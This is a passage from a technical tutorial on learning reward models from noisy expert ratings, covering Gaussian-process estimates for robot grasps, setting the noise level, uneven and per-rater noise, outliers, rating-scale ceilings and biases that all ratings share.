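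In another example that starts from the same prior, the robot uses both grasps A and B in one attempt, and the expert scores the attempt 120 in total. The sum of the two rewards has a variance of 10,000 + 10,000 + 2 × 6,000 = 32,000, and the expert's noise raises the variance of the score to 32,400. The score's covariance with R(A) is 10,000 + 6,000 = 16,000. The posterior mean of A is therefore 16,000/32,400 × 120 = 59.3, with a standard deviation of 45.8, and B has the same mean and standard deviation. The total is now known to within about 20 points, but the difference between the two rewards is exactly as uncertain as before, because the score doesn't show how much each grasp contributed.

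A rated difference, by contrast, narrows the estimate of the difference between two rewards much more than the estimate of either reward. If the expert judges grasp A to be 40 points better than grasp B, the model estimates the difference at 38.1, with a standard deviation of 19.5. It estimates the individual rewards at 19.0 and −19.0, each with a standard deviation of 90, because both grasps could be good or both bad.

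Ratings and comparisons are more useful together. Suppose the expert rates A at 80 and also judges it 40 points better than B. The estimate for B is then 37.7, and its standard deviation is 27.2, compared with 80.9 with the rating of A alone. The calculation uses the same equations, with one matrix row for each rating or comparison.

These figures assume that σ_n² is 400 for every kind of answer, which is probably too simple. An expert adding up the merits of a long attempt may well make larger errors than one judging a single grasp. The equations can allow for this, since *Gaussian Processes* shows that the noise can have any known covariance matrix, but someone would first have to estimate that matrix.

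Wilde and colleagues have users move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one robot movement to another. This would be a linear query if the slider's position were proportional to the difference in reward. A plain choice between two movements is harder to treat as a linear query because it gives the sign of the difference but not its size. Lindner and colleagues include comparisons among the answers that a linear query can represent, but Gaussian error is only an approximation for a plain choice.

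### Choosing the features

The model can apply what it learns about A to B only because they are close under a distance measure that depends on the features in the outcome. Daniel and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen suitable features and put the choice outside the scope of both papers. This is a large assumption, because choosing features takes some of the same knowledge of the task as writing a reward by hand. Choosing features is still easier, since an engineer might guess that fingertip forces matter without knowing which forces make a good grasp.

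Daniel and colleagues' simulated reaching task shows how much the choice of features matters. The true reward was 1,000 minus 100 times the distance between the arm's tip and the target. With that distance as its only feature, the model would have had to learn a straight line. They deliberately made the problem harder by giving it the angles of the arm's five joints instead, so it had to learn both how the angles determine the tip's position and how that position determines the reward.

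Extra features increase the number of ratings needed. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives the fastest rate at which any method can be guaranteed to reduce its squared error as the number of ratings n grows:

squared error ∝ n^(−2m/(2m + d))

Here d is the number of features and m is the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. If m is 3, reducing the squared error to a tenth eventually takes about 15 times as many ratings with one feature and 68 times as many with five. Gaussian process regression can achieve this rate with a Matérn kernel, which has adjustable smoothness, if the kernel's smoothness matches the reward's. It can also converge to the right function when the errors aren't Gaussian.

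These results assume that the rated outcomes are spread over the whole space of possible outcomes. In reward learning, the policy produces the outcomes that are rated, so the model may become accurate for the grasps the robot already uses and remain inaccurate for the rest.

In the 2015 paper, Daniel and colleagues use automatic relevance determination to reduce the burden of choosing features. This method gives each feature its own length scale, estimated from the ratings. If a feature is irrelevant to the reward, its length scale becomes very long, so differences in that feature barely affect the predictions. This helps with superfluous features, but it can't make up for a missing one, such as the orientation of the box.

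### The cost of the calculation

Solving the equations that involve K + σ_n² I takes most of the computing time. The usual method, Cholesky factorisation, takes about n³/6 steps according to *Regression*, and it requires storing a matrix with n² entries. The expert gave 27 ratings in the longest grasping trial, which means about 3,300 steps, a negligible number. The matrix occupies 800 megabytes at standard precision for 10,000 ratings, and 8 terabytes for a million.

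One expert will never give that many ratings, so the amount of computation matters mainly for datasets pooled from many people. *gp2Scale* (2025) has fitted exact Gaussian processes to 10 million points, and disputes what it describes as a widely held belief that they are suitable only for fewer than 10,000. The method uses kernels that fall to exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so most entries in the matrix are zero, and divides the work among many computers.

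*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes several methods that need less computation. One summarises a large dataset with a small number of representative points, but this changes the posterior itself, so its uncertainty is also approximate. Iterative solvers keep the original posterior and improve a numerical solution step by step until it is accurate enough. They suit a system that receives ratings one at a time because the solver can start from the solution it found before the latest rating instead of from zero, as *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (2025) shows.

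## How is the noise level set, and what does it change?

The calculations so far took the noise variance σ_n² to be 400, but nobody knows this number before the ratings start. Like the signal variance σ_f² and the length scale ℓ, it is a hyperparameter, a setting that affects the estimates for every grasp. A developer can choose σ_n² by judgement, measure it by asking the expert to rate the same grasps twice, or estimate it from the ratings that train the reward model, as Daniel and colleagues did.

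### What a wrong noise level does

Suppose the expert has rated grasp A once, at 80, and the prior is the same as before. The estimate of A's latent reward then depends on the assumed noise as follows.

| Assumed σ_n | Posterior mean of A | Posterior standard deviation of A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 76.9 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 70.7 |

If the true σ_n is 20, assuming it is 5 hardly changes the estimate but makes the model badly overconfident. Its 95 per cent interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate and would contain the latent reward only about 38 per cent of the time.

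The estimates themselves go wrong when similar grasps have different ratings. In the earlier example, the expert rated two nearly identical grasps 40 and 80, and the model, with a σ_n of 20, predicted 68 for a firmer grasp that nobody had rated. It predicts 171 with a σ_n of 5 and 205 with no noise term.

With a σ_n of 100, the noise variance equals the signal variance, so a single rating gets a weight of only one half. Estimates based on fewer ratings shrink more, which can change the ranking of grasps, whereas halving every estimate would not. This matters even to a policy that only needs to know which grasp is best. Suppose an unrelated grasp C has four ratings that average 60. With a σ_n of 20, the estimates are 77 for A and 59 for C. With a σ_n of 100, they are 40 and 48, so the model ranks C above A.

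More ratings reduce the damage from overestimating the noise. Ten ratings of A that average 80 would raise its estimate to 73 even with a σ_n of 100. But a system that requests ratings only when its uncertainty is large relative to the noise may never collect those ten, because overestimating the noise also makes it request ratings less often.

### The marginal likelihood

The usual way to estimate hyperparameters is to choose the values that make the expert's ratings most probable. The latent rewards are unknown, so the calculation averages over every reward function that the Gaussian process allows, weighted by its prior probability. The result is called the marginal likelihood. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, gives its logarithm:

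log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ **y** − ½ log |K + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first part, the fit term, is strongly negative when the ratings are much further from the prior mean, or from each other, than the model allows. The second, the complexity term, contains the determinant of the ratings' covariance matrix. The determinant grows with the range of ratings that are plausible under the model. A model that allows almost any ratings spreads its probability thinly, so it can't assign much to the ones the expert gave. The last part is the same for every choice of hyperparameters.

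Williams also writes the marginal likelihood as a series of predictions, in which the model predicts each rating from the ones before it. This helps show why both small and large noise levels can score badly. Suppose the expert rates grasp A 80 and then 40. After the 80, a model with a σ_n of 5 predicts a next rating of 79.8 with a standard deviation of 7.1, so a 40 is more than five standard deviations away. With a σ_n of 20, the prediction is 77 with a standard deviation of 28, so a 40 is only about 1.3 standard deviations away. With a σ_n of 100, the prediction is exactly 40, but the standard deviation is 122. The model spreads its probability so widely that it gives little to a rating of 40, and nearly as much to a rating of 100.

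The table shows the two terms for this pair of ratings, with σ_f² held at 10,000.

| σ_n | Fit term | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −16.2 | −6.6 | −22.7 |
| 20 | −1.2 | −8.0 | −9.1 |
| 28 | −0.7 | −8.3 | −9.0 |
| 100 | −0.2 | −9.8 | −9.9 |

The sum is highest at a σ_n of about 28. Compared with that value, the ratings are 0.86 times as probable at a σ_n of 20, 0.39 times as probable at 100, and about a millionth as probable at 5. One repeated rating is therefore strong evidence against very small noise but weak evidence against very large noise.

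Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, sums up the complexity term's effect as "Occam's Razor is automatic". A Gaussian process with a short enough length scale can fit almost any ratings exactly, and the complexity term penalises this flexibility. But *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) warns that accounts like this make maximising the marginal likelihood sound safer than it is. It can underfit, and because it picks a single setting and ignores how uncertain that setting is, it can also overfit in much the same way as ordinary curve fitting.

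### A smooth reward with large noise, or a wiggly one with small noise

The two ratings above were informative because they described the same grasp, so all of their disagreement had to be noise. If every rating describes a different grasp, the ratings could also differ because the grasps have different rewards.

In the extreme case, all the rated grasps are many length scales apart. Their rewards are then uncorrelated, so K + σ_n² I is (σ_f² + σ_n²) I, and the marginal likelihood depends only on the sum of the two variances. If the ratings scatter widely, the marginal likelihood is the same whether we assume that a perfectly consistent expert rated grasps that differ a lot or that an erratic expert rated grasps that are all equally good.

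When the grasps are closer together, the two explanations can appear as separate peaks in the marginal likelihood. A set of course exercises, also titled *Gaussian Processes*, includes seven data points for which this happens. If we multiply the outputs by 100, the signal variance becomes 10,000, as in the running example. The points can then stand for ratings of seven grasps, with grip force relative to some standard grip as the input.

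| Grip force | −5 | −3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.9 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | −50 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 70 |

One peak has a length scale of 1 and a σ_n of 18. With these values, the reward rises and falls several times as the grip gets firmer, and the ratings are quite accurate. The other peak has a length scale of 10.7 and a σ_n of 47. The reward then climbs gently with force, and most of the ups and downs in the ratings are the expert's errors.

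The choice matters for the grasp with a force of 1, which the expert rated 0. The wiggly fit estimates its reward at 2 and the smooth fit at 47. By the formula above, the wiggly fit's peak is about 2.5 times as high as the smooth fit's, which is very weak evidence for deciding whether this grasp is mediocre or fairly good. Williams shows a similar pair of fits and calls such peaks "different interpretations of the data".

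Software usually starts from a guess and climbs to a nearby peak, so a developer may never learn that another peak exists. In the exercise, starting the optimiser at a length scale of 1 produced the wiggly fit, and starting it at 10 produced the smooth fit.

scikit-learn's *Ability of Gaussian process regression (GPR) to estimate data noise-level* has a clearer failure. Its 20 data points come from a sine curve plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. From a poor starting point, the optimiser settled on a noise standard deviation of 0.72 and an almost infinite length scale. The fitted curve was flat, so it treated the entire sine wave as noise. The better peak, with a noise standard deviation of 0.37, made the data about 160 times as probable, and ten random restarts were enough to find it.

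Restarts help with the search, but they can't determine which peak is right when both are plausible, as with the seven grasps. Broderick (2024) recommends plotting the results of several restarts, which would at least show an engineer that the data support more than one fit.

*Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) argues that the marginal likelihood is unlikely to have multiple peaks if the model suits the data and the signal is strong compared with the noise. With noisy or sparse data, it may have a long tail or no clear maximum. Expert ratings of robot behaviour are always sparse and often noisy, so they are close to the worst case.

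### What happens with very few data points

Topa and Honkela (2012), in *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series*, tested likelihood-based estimates on very small datasets. They studied gene activity, which biologists often measure at fewer than nine time points. In one example, they took seven points from a smooth curve and added noise with a variance of 0.09. Maximum likelihood estimated the variance at about 0.005, so the estimated standard deviation was roughly a quarter of the true one. As a result, the fitted curve passed almost exactly through the noisy points, even though most of them were off the true curve.

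They then simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes from 5 to 15 points. With the smallest datasets, nearly every fit had a length scale too short for the spacing of the data, and a significant fraction had almost no noise. The problem became less common with more points but didn't disappear.

Topa and Honkela tried two remedies for overfitting, a lower limit on the length scale and a limited range for the noise variance. In an example with seven points, limiting only the length scale caused underfitting instead, because real signal could then be counted as noise. Limiting only the noise variance left the overfitting in place. Using both limits gave a reasonable curve. With five points, using both produced the most accurate of the four fits in 59 per cent of datasets, compared with 8 per cent for using neither. With 15 points, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so the limits made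 little difference.

The comparison somewhat favours the limits, because the permitted range for the noise variance, 0.01 to 0.1, contained the true value. Results were also more mixed on real data, where the researchers modelled how each of four regulators affects 6,795 fruit fly genes. Without limits, the length scale was too short in 13.9 per cent of fits for one regulator, whose measured signal was especially weak, and in almost none for the other three.

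Others have had the same difficulty. *Adaptation of Engineering Wake Models using Gaussian Process Regression and High-Fidelity Simulation* (2020), a study of wind turbines, describes fits to a few points that gave very small values for both the noise and the length scales. mogp-emulator's *Gaussian Process Demo with Small Sample Size* uses six samples to show that maximum likelihood with a zero prior mean performs poorly and that priors on the hyperparameters help.

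Overestimating the length scale is a danger too, along with underestimating the noise. According to *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), short and long length scales often explain a small dataset about equally well, and the likelihood may be highest at one that is too long. The model then assumes that distant grasps are more alike than they are, and is overconfident about grasps nobody has rated.

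### Asking the expert to rate the same thing twice

The most direct way to tell noise from real differences is to show the expert the same recording again. The reward model isn't needed for this. If both ratings have independent errors of variance σ_n², their difference has variance 2σ_n², whatever the latent reward is. With m pairs of ratings whose differences are d₁ to d_m, the estimate is

σ_n² ≈ (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_m²) / 2m

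Suppose the expert rates five grasps twice, and the two ratings differ by 40, 10, 15, 20 and 5 points. The squared differences sum to 2,350, and dividing by 10 gives a noise variance of 235, or a σ_n of about 15. If the errors are Gaussian, the 95 per cent confidence interval for σ_n is about 10 to 38. This interval is wide, but it excludes the values of 5 and 100 that caused problems earlier.

The next table shows how the interval narrows with more pairs, assuming that the estimate of σ_n is 20 each time.

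| Pairs of ratings | 95% confidence interval for σ_n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 640 |
| 5 | 12 to 49 |
| 10 | 14 to 35 |
| 50 | 17 to 25 |

A single pair of repeat ratings is nearly useless for setting an upper limit on the noise level, because even a very erratic expert will sometimes give the same rating twice by luck. After about ten pairs, each new repeat adds little, and rating a new grasp is probably more useful.

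Rating one grasp six times would be as informative about the noise level as rating five grasps twice, and would take six ratings instead of ten. But this works only if the noise is the same for every grasp. An expert who sees one recording six times is also likely to recognise it.

An expert who remembers the first rating may repeat it, which makes the noise estimate too low. Waiting longer between the ratings reduces this problem but gives the expert's standards time to drift, as they did for most of Yu and colleagues' workers. The differences between the two ratings then include drift as well as noise. If all the second ratings are higher, a developer can subtract the average change before estimating the noise.

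Repeats also measure only the expert's inconsistency, not the noise caused by features missing from the outcome. Topa and Honkela describe one solution from earlier work on gene data, which treats the variance between repeats as an approximate lower limit for the noise variance and the total variance of the data as an approximate upper limit.

Near repeats are an easier substitute. The wind-turbine study recommends including some similar inputs with different outputs to help estimate the noise. The seven grasps above contain two such pairs, at forces of 0 and 0.1 and of 4.9 and 5, and the ratings in each pair differ by 30 points. If the reward hardly changes over so small a difference in force, σ_n is about 21, close to the wiggly fit's 18. But with only two pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from 11 to 133, which also includes the smooth fit's 47.

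### Using a prior, or averaging over the possibilities

A developer who can't afford repeat ratings may still know roughly how noisy experts tend to be, and can express this as a prior on σ_n. The prior multiplies the marginal likelihood.

For the seven grasps, suppose the prior for σ_n is centred on 20, with about two thirds of its probability within a factor of 1.5 of that value. This prior makes a σ_n of 18 about nine times as plausible as 47. Combined with the marginal likelihood, it favours the wiggly peak by about 23 to 1. If the prior were centred on 50, the combination would favour the smooth peak by about 10 to 1. So with seven ratings, the prior largely determines the answer. This dependence is uncomfortable, but choosing the higher peak without a prior also draws a strong conclusion from weak evidence.

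Instead of choosing one setting, a developer can average the predictions over all plausible hyperparameters, weighted by how well each explains the ratings. As a rough illustration, we can weight the two peaks in proportion to their heights, 72 and 28 per cent. The estimate for the grasp rated 0 is then about 14. The difference between the two fits adds a standard deviation of about 20 points to each fit's own uncertainty. A proper average would also include the settings around each peak, so a broad peak would get more weight than its height alone would give it.

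Averaging over possible values represents the model's uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Topa and Honkela considered whether picking a single best value had caused their very short length scales, and concluded that it had not. In their example, the marginal likelihood had a smooth maximum at short length scales, so an average would also have given those length scales a lot of weight. They point out that an earlier method based entirely on averaging still needed limits on the length scale.

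A developer can also use cross-validation, which means leaving out each rating in turn, predicting it from the others and choosing the hyperparameters that predict best. Williams notes that this should be more robust than the marginal likelihood when the model's assumptions are wrong. However, scoring the predictions by squared error alone gives only the ratio of σ_n² to σ_f², so the uncertainty of the predictions remains unknown.

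### Six ratings on a robot

Daniel and colleagues found the signal variance, the length scales and the noise variance by maximising the likelihood, and repeated this after each round of learning. The expert gave 6, 12 and 27 ratings in the three grasping trials.

Six ratings are very few for this purpose. A separate length scale for the force at each of the hand's five fingertips would have given the model seven hyperparameters, more than the number of ratings in the shortest trial. Topa and Honkela's datasets were about as small, but they had only one input.

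The algorithm also never requested a second rating of the same outcome. Ratings of nearly identical outcomes must have been rare too, since it requested ratings only where its uncertainty was well above the estimated noise. This saves the expert's time, but repeated ratings would have been the best evidence of how noisy the expert is.

Even so, the robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials. A poor noise estimate may not have mattered much, because the expert used a scale from −1000 to 1000 and a grasp that drops the box is far worse than one that holds it. If such differences are much larger than the rating errors, the posterior mean, which is all the policy used, will rank the grasps sensibly over a wide range of noise levels. The trials therefore provide little evidence that the noise estimate was right. Daniel and colleagues don't report the estimate for the robot or for the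 simulations, where they could have compared it with the standard deviation of 20 they programmed in.

With only six ratings, a prior on the noise seems more sensible than using half of them for repeats. Yu and colleagues' data on robot clips implied a σ_n of roughly 11 to 15 per cent of the scale's range, which would be 220 to 300 points here. The prior should be wide enough to allow for much smaller values, because an expert who knows the task may well rate more consistently than crowdworkers watching an arm press a button. With 27 ratings, five could be repeats, which would show whether the prior was badly wrong.

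## What if the noise is uneven, or the errors do not average out?

The noise model so far uses one σ_n for every rating and rater, with errors that follow a bell curve and average to zero. Real experts' ratings violate all of these assumptions. Some violations mainly reduce accuracy and have standard remedies. An error that all the ratings share is more serious, because we can't detect it by collecting more ratings.

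### Some behaviour is harder to rate

An expert will probably give a low score every time to a grasp that drops the box, but may waver over one that holds it at a slight tilt. Some recordings may also be blurred. A Gaussian process can allow for this if each rating has its own noise variance. *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation* (2019) shows that the equation for the posterior mean stays the same, except that a diagonal matrix with a separate variance for each rating replaces σ_n² I, which repeats one number along its diagonal.

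Suppose the expert gives grasp A a rating of 80 from a clear recording (σ_n = 10) and 40 from a blurred one (σ_n = 30). Each rating is weighted by 1/σ_n², so the clear recording counts nine times as much. With the same prior as before, the estimate for A is 75, with a standard deviation of 9. When σ_n was 20 for both ratings, the estimate was 59.

Nobody knows these variances in advance. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) describes a method by Goldberg and colleagues that uses two Gaussian processes, one for the latent reward and one for the logarithm of the noise variance. The method needs a lot of data because it estimates the noise from how far the ratings fall from a reward function that is itself uncertain. Even a single σ_n was hard to estimate from a handful of ratings, so for a robot with 27 ratings it is probably better to assume the noise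 is constant.

Language-model datasets are large enough to try it. The reward model is then a neural network with two outputs for each answer, a mean μ(o) and a noise variance σ_n²(o). For each rating y, training minimises

½ log σ_n²(o) + (y − μ(o))² / 2σ_n²(o)

This is the negative logarithm of the rating's Gaussian probability, apart from a constant. The second term divides the squared error by the predicted noise variance, so predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error. The first term penalizes large predicted variances. For a given error, the total is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error.

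### When a poor fit looks like noise

Raising the variance makes sense if the error came from the expert. But early in training, most errors come from the network, which hasn't learned the reward yet. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) how raising the variance for these errors can stop the network from ever learning parts of the function.

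A rating's pull on the predicted mean is its error divided by the noise variance, σ_n². Suppose the network misses one rating by 4 points and another by 40, and its predicted σ_n has adjusted to match each error. The pulls are 4/16 = 0.25 and 40/1,600 = 0.025, so the badly fitted rating has a tenth of the other's influence. Under ordinary least squares, it would have ten times the other's influence. Training therefore improves the fit where it is already good, which shrinks the variance there and increases the imbalance.

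Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a sine curve with almost no noise. After ten million updates, the network fitted only part of the curve and treated the rest as noise, while a network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000. They also trained networks to predict how an object slides when a simulated agent acts on it. The Gaussian loss gave very little weight to some of the data, and these were the most important cases, where the object's motion was not trivial to predict.

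For grasps, the equivalent would be the narrow range of grip force at which the box starts to slip. Ratings drop abruptly there, so a network may fit them badly at first, treat the error as noise in the expert's ratings, and never learn where the drop is.

Seitzer and colleagues propose a remedy called β-NLL, which multiplies each rating's loss by σ_n(o)^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β to 0 leaves the Gaussian loss unchanged, while setting it to 1 trains the mean exactly as in least squares. They recommend starting at 0.5, which weights ratings by 1/σ_n instead of 1/σ_n². In a simulated pick-and-place task, this reduced the prediction error by about 41 per cent compared with the ordinary Gaussian loss.

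Plain squared error is still hard to beat if only the mean matters. It was statistically tied with the most accurate method on each of 12 standard regression datasets, while β-NLL with β = 0.5 was tied on seven and the ordinary Gaussian loss on five.

Later methods separate the two outputs further. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a training procedure that keeps the mean as accurate as in a network with no variance output. The procedure prevents the variance output from influencing the features it shares with the mean output, as Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026).

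Jordahn and colleagues trained each network until its mean predictions had converged, and they mostly did not see the problem, but they did see the variance collapse to nearly zero. A large network can fit every training rating exactly, including the expert's errors, and once no error is left, the variance that maximizes the likelihood is zero. To solve this, they train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. On most of the molecular properties they tested, this gave the held-out data a higher likelihood than any method that trained both outputs together.

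The same recipe seems safe for reward models, since adding the variance can't damage the predicted rewards. But it can't improve them either, because noisy ratings have already had their full influence on the mean. The older problem is still being studied, and *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses it for imbalanced datasets under the name "optimization laziness".

There is little evidence so far that modelling uneven noise helps a reward model rank answers. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) fitted language models to ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, then checked how often the models scored the better of two answers higher. With two different base models, the version with the Gaussian loss was right 91.7 and 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 and 88.3 per cent for a version with no variance output.

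A third version did better than both, at 92.9 and 89.9 per cent. It draws a random reward from the predicted Gaussian and minimises the squared distance to the rating. On average, that loss equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so it is lowest when the predicted variance is zero. The improvement therefore probably didn't come from a good estimate of the rating noise.

When ratings come from many people, a large variance may also mean that they want different things. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* interprets its variances this way, treating split votes as information about the range of preferences. If raters do want different things, a loss that gives less weight to contested answers discounts real opinions along with mistakes.

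### Raters who use the scale differently

Some of the disagreement between people is only about how to use the scale. To correct for it, Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), starts from a trained reward model and assumes that each rater's scores follow

score = slope × predicted reward + offset + error

with a separate slope and offset for each rater. Someone who keeps every score between 60 and 80 has a small slope, and someone generous has a high offset. Least squares gives a first estimate of both, but the estimate is poor for a person with only a few ratings. PEBS therefore shrinks it toward the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

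B / (B + V)

where B is the variance of the slopes or offsets across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The same formula gave a single rating of 80 a weight of 10,000/10,400 earlier, with grasps in place of raters.

In PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot answers, Raj estimates that offsets have a variance of about 116 across raters and that single scores have an error of about 23.5 points. A rater with 6 ratings then gets a weight of 0.56, and one with 50 gets 0.91. If both score answers 15 points higher than average, PEBS estimates their offsets as about 8 and 14 points above average, respectively. PEBS assumes the same error variance for everyone, so a careless rater's scores count as much as a careful one's.

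Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting scores that the fit had not used.

| Correction | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slopes and offsets, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate slopes and offsets, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS's error is 8.58 per cent lower than that of the single slope and offset. Most of the gain comes from fitting the raters separately, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. Shrinking only the offsets lowers the error by 7.46 per cent, and a similar gain appears even when the predicted rewards are shuffled at random, so PEBS is mainly learning which raters give high scores. The correction removes 2 points of error on a 100-point scale and leaves 23.

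PEBS's gain fell to 5.88 per cent in a stricter test that held out whole conversations. P-GenRM, a competing method that groups users into learned types, achieved 8.13 per cent in that test. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters. With about three ratings per person, it did worse than the single slope and offset, and Raj advises waiting until each person has given at least five ratings.

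### Why the correction cannot improve the ranking

The reward model picked the answer that the rater preferred in 68.34 per cent of pairs, with or without individual corrections, because a correction with a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher. For example, if two answers have predicted rewards of 40 and 50, and a rater has a slope of 1.5 and an offset of 10, the corrected scores are 70 and 85. The offset raises both scores equally, and the slope only changes the size of the gap between them. Raj proves that the same holds for choosing the best answer from any list. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

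PEBS can therefore describe a strict rater and a generous one, but not two raters who prefer different answers. It is useful only where the size of a reward matters, as in reinforcement learning, where a policy's updates depend on how large the rewards are.

Raj ran one test with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on uncorrected rewards collapsed once the policy had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training on PEBS rewards did not. A separate judge's reward was 2.16 points higher with PEBS. But multiplying rewards by a positive slope has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Tuning that penalty might therefore provide some of the benefit without any information about the raters.

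PEBS greatly increased the error on some base models (the language models from which developers build reward models). These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rated attributes as five raters. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, PEBS raised their error on that attribute by 171 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 110 per cent for Yi-1.5-34B. The error also rose by about 60 per cent for two mixture-of-experts models, though these had a narrower training set-up. For Phi-3-medium, it fell by 42 per cent.

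The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to every answer. A slope is hard to estimate when the predicted reward barely varies, which may explain the failures, although Raj doesn't claim to have shown this. With real people as the raters, PEBS reduced the error in all six combinations of two datasets and three reward models, one of them a smaller Llama model. A developer should still check that the reward model's scores are reasonably spread out before fitting slopes to them.

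### Outliers

Experts sometimes enter a rating by mistake. Suppose an expert rates the same grasp 58, 60 and 62, and then 0 after clicking the wrong end of the scale. The Gaussian model without a prior returns the average, 45, which is far from all four ratings. Under Gaussian noise, a rating's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its error, so the worst rating has the most influence.

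Student's t-distribution resembles the bell curve in the middle but gives large errors a much higher probability. With a scale of 10 and four degrees of freedom, which control how common large errors are, the best estimate from the same ratings is 58. A rating's influence on the estimate now grows until its error reaches 20 points and then declines. This distribution suits the human data described earlier, in which most people were fairly consistent and a few were very inconsistent.

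The posterior then no longer has an exact formula, so the software has to approximate it. Seitzer and colleagues also trained neural networks with losses based on Student's t-distribution. These losses generally gave held-out data a higher probability than β-NLL did, but their mean predictions were less accurate except on some small datasets.

An outlier can also be correct. If the 0 belonged to a fourth grasp, nearly identical to the other three, it might be the only evidence that this kind of grasp sometimes drops the box. A model that discounts outliers would discount that evidence. With so few ratings, showing the expert the recording again is a better way to check whether the 0 is correct than choosing a different distribution.

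### Ceilings and floors

Ratings near the end of a scale can't err equally in both directions. Suppose a grasp has a latent reward of 95 and σ_n is 15. Under the Gaussian model, 37 per cent of its ratings would exceed 100, but the scale ends at 100. If the expert gives 100 whenever the rating would have been higher, the average rating is 91, and collecting more ratings only narrows the model's uncertainty around 91.

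The ceiling also compresses differences between good grasps.

| Latent reward | Average rating with a ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|
| 85 | 83.8 |
| 95 | 91.2 |
| 100 | 94.0 |

A 15-point gap between the best and worst of these grasps shrinks to about 10 points. An already good policy will mostly produce behaviour near the ceiling, so the compression is worst where training most depends on telling one attempt from another. The ratings also vary less there because the ceiling cuts off the upper half of the errors. A network with a variance output would therefore predict low variance for these ratings and give them extra weight.

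A statistician would treat a rating of 100 as "at least 100". Each such rating contributes to the likelihood the probability that latent reward plus noise exceeds 100, instead of the probability density at exactly 100. For ratings of 85, 90, 100 and 100, this gives an estimate of 99.7, compared with a plain average of 93.8. The method assumes that the expert would have given a higher rating on a longer scale. If 100 means "no faults", the correction adds a difference that the expert doesn't see.

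The median avoids some of the problem. If a grasp has a latent reward of 95, half its ratings would fall above 95 with or without the ceiling, so the median stays at 95 while the average drops. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating distribution and uses the median as the reward. The quantiles needn't be symmetrical, so they can also describe lopsided noise. The distance between them shows how uncertain each reward is, and the paper uses it to give uncertain rewards less weight when training the policy.

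Ratings on coarse scales fit a Gaussian distribution least well. Raj derived a formula that uses Gaussian assumptions to predict how much PEBS will help on a new dataset. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets, but on MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 18 per cent and the actual gain was 0.5 per cent. Raj suggests replacing the Gaussian there with Student's t or with a beta-binomial distribution, which assigns probability only to the points on the scale.

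### Errors that every rating shares

A ceiling is at least visible, because the ratings pile up at 100. An expert's habit of overrating fast grasps leaves no such trace, because it is part of the latent reward R(o). To call it an error we need some other standard, such as the reward the developer intended, R*(o). Then

rating = R*(o) + b(o) + η

where b(o) is the bias for each outcome and η is the usual zero-mean noise.

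Only the sum R*(o) + b(o) affects the ratings. An unbiased expert whose intended reward equalled that sum would produce the same ratings with the same probabilities, so ratings alone can't distinguish the two explanations, however many are collected. Uneven variances and Student's t don't help because they describe only η. Repeat ratings don't help either, because they contain the same bias. PEBS would remove an individual's unusual offset, but if every rater overrates fast grasps, the population average does too, and shrinkage pulls everyone toward that average.

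A constant bias does little harm, because adding ten points to every grasp leaves their ranking unchanged. Bias does damage when it varies between behaviours. Suppose a slow grasp has an intended reward of 70 and a fast one has 60, but the expert adds 20 points for speed. After a hundred ratings of each with a σ_n of 20, the model estimates the rewards at about 70 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 2. It then assigns a probability of almost 1 to the fast grasp being better, although the slow grasp has the higher intended reward, and a policy trained on the model will learn to be fast.

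Detecting such a bias requires information from outside the ratings. A robotics lab could attach a sensor to the box and measure its tilt in a few of the rated attempts. If the expert rated fast grasps higher than the measurements justified, the lab could estimate the bias and subtract it from the ratings of the other fast grasps.

### Binary ratings and flip rates

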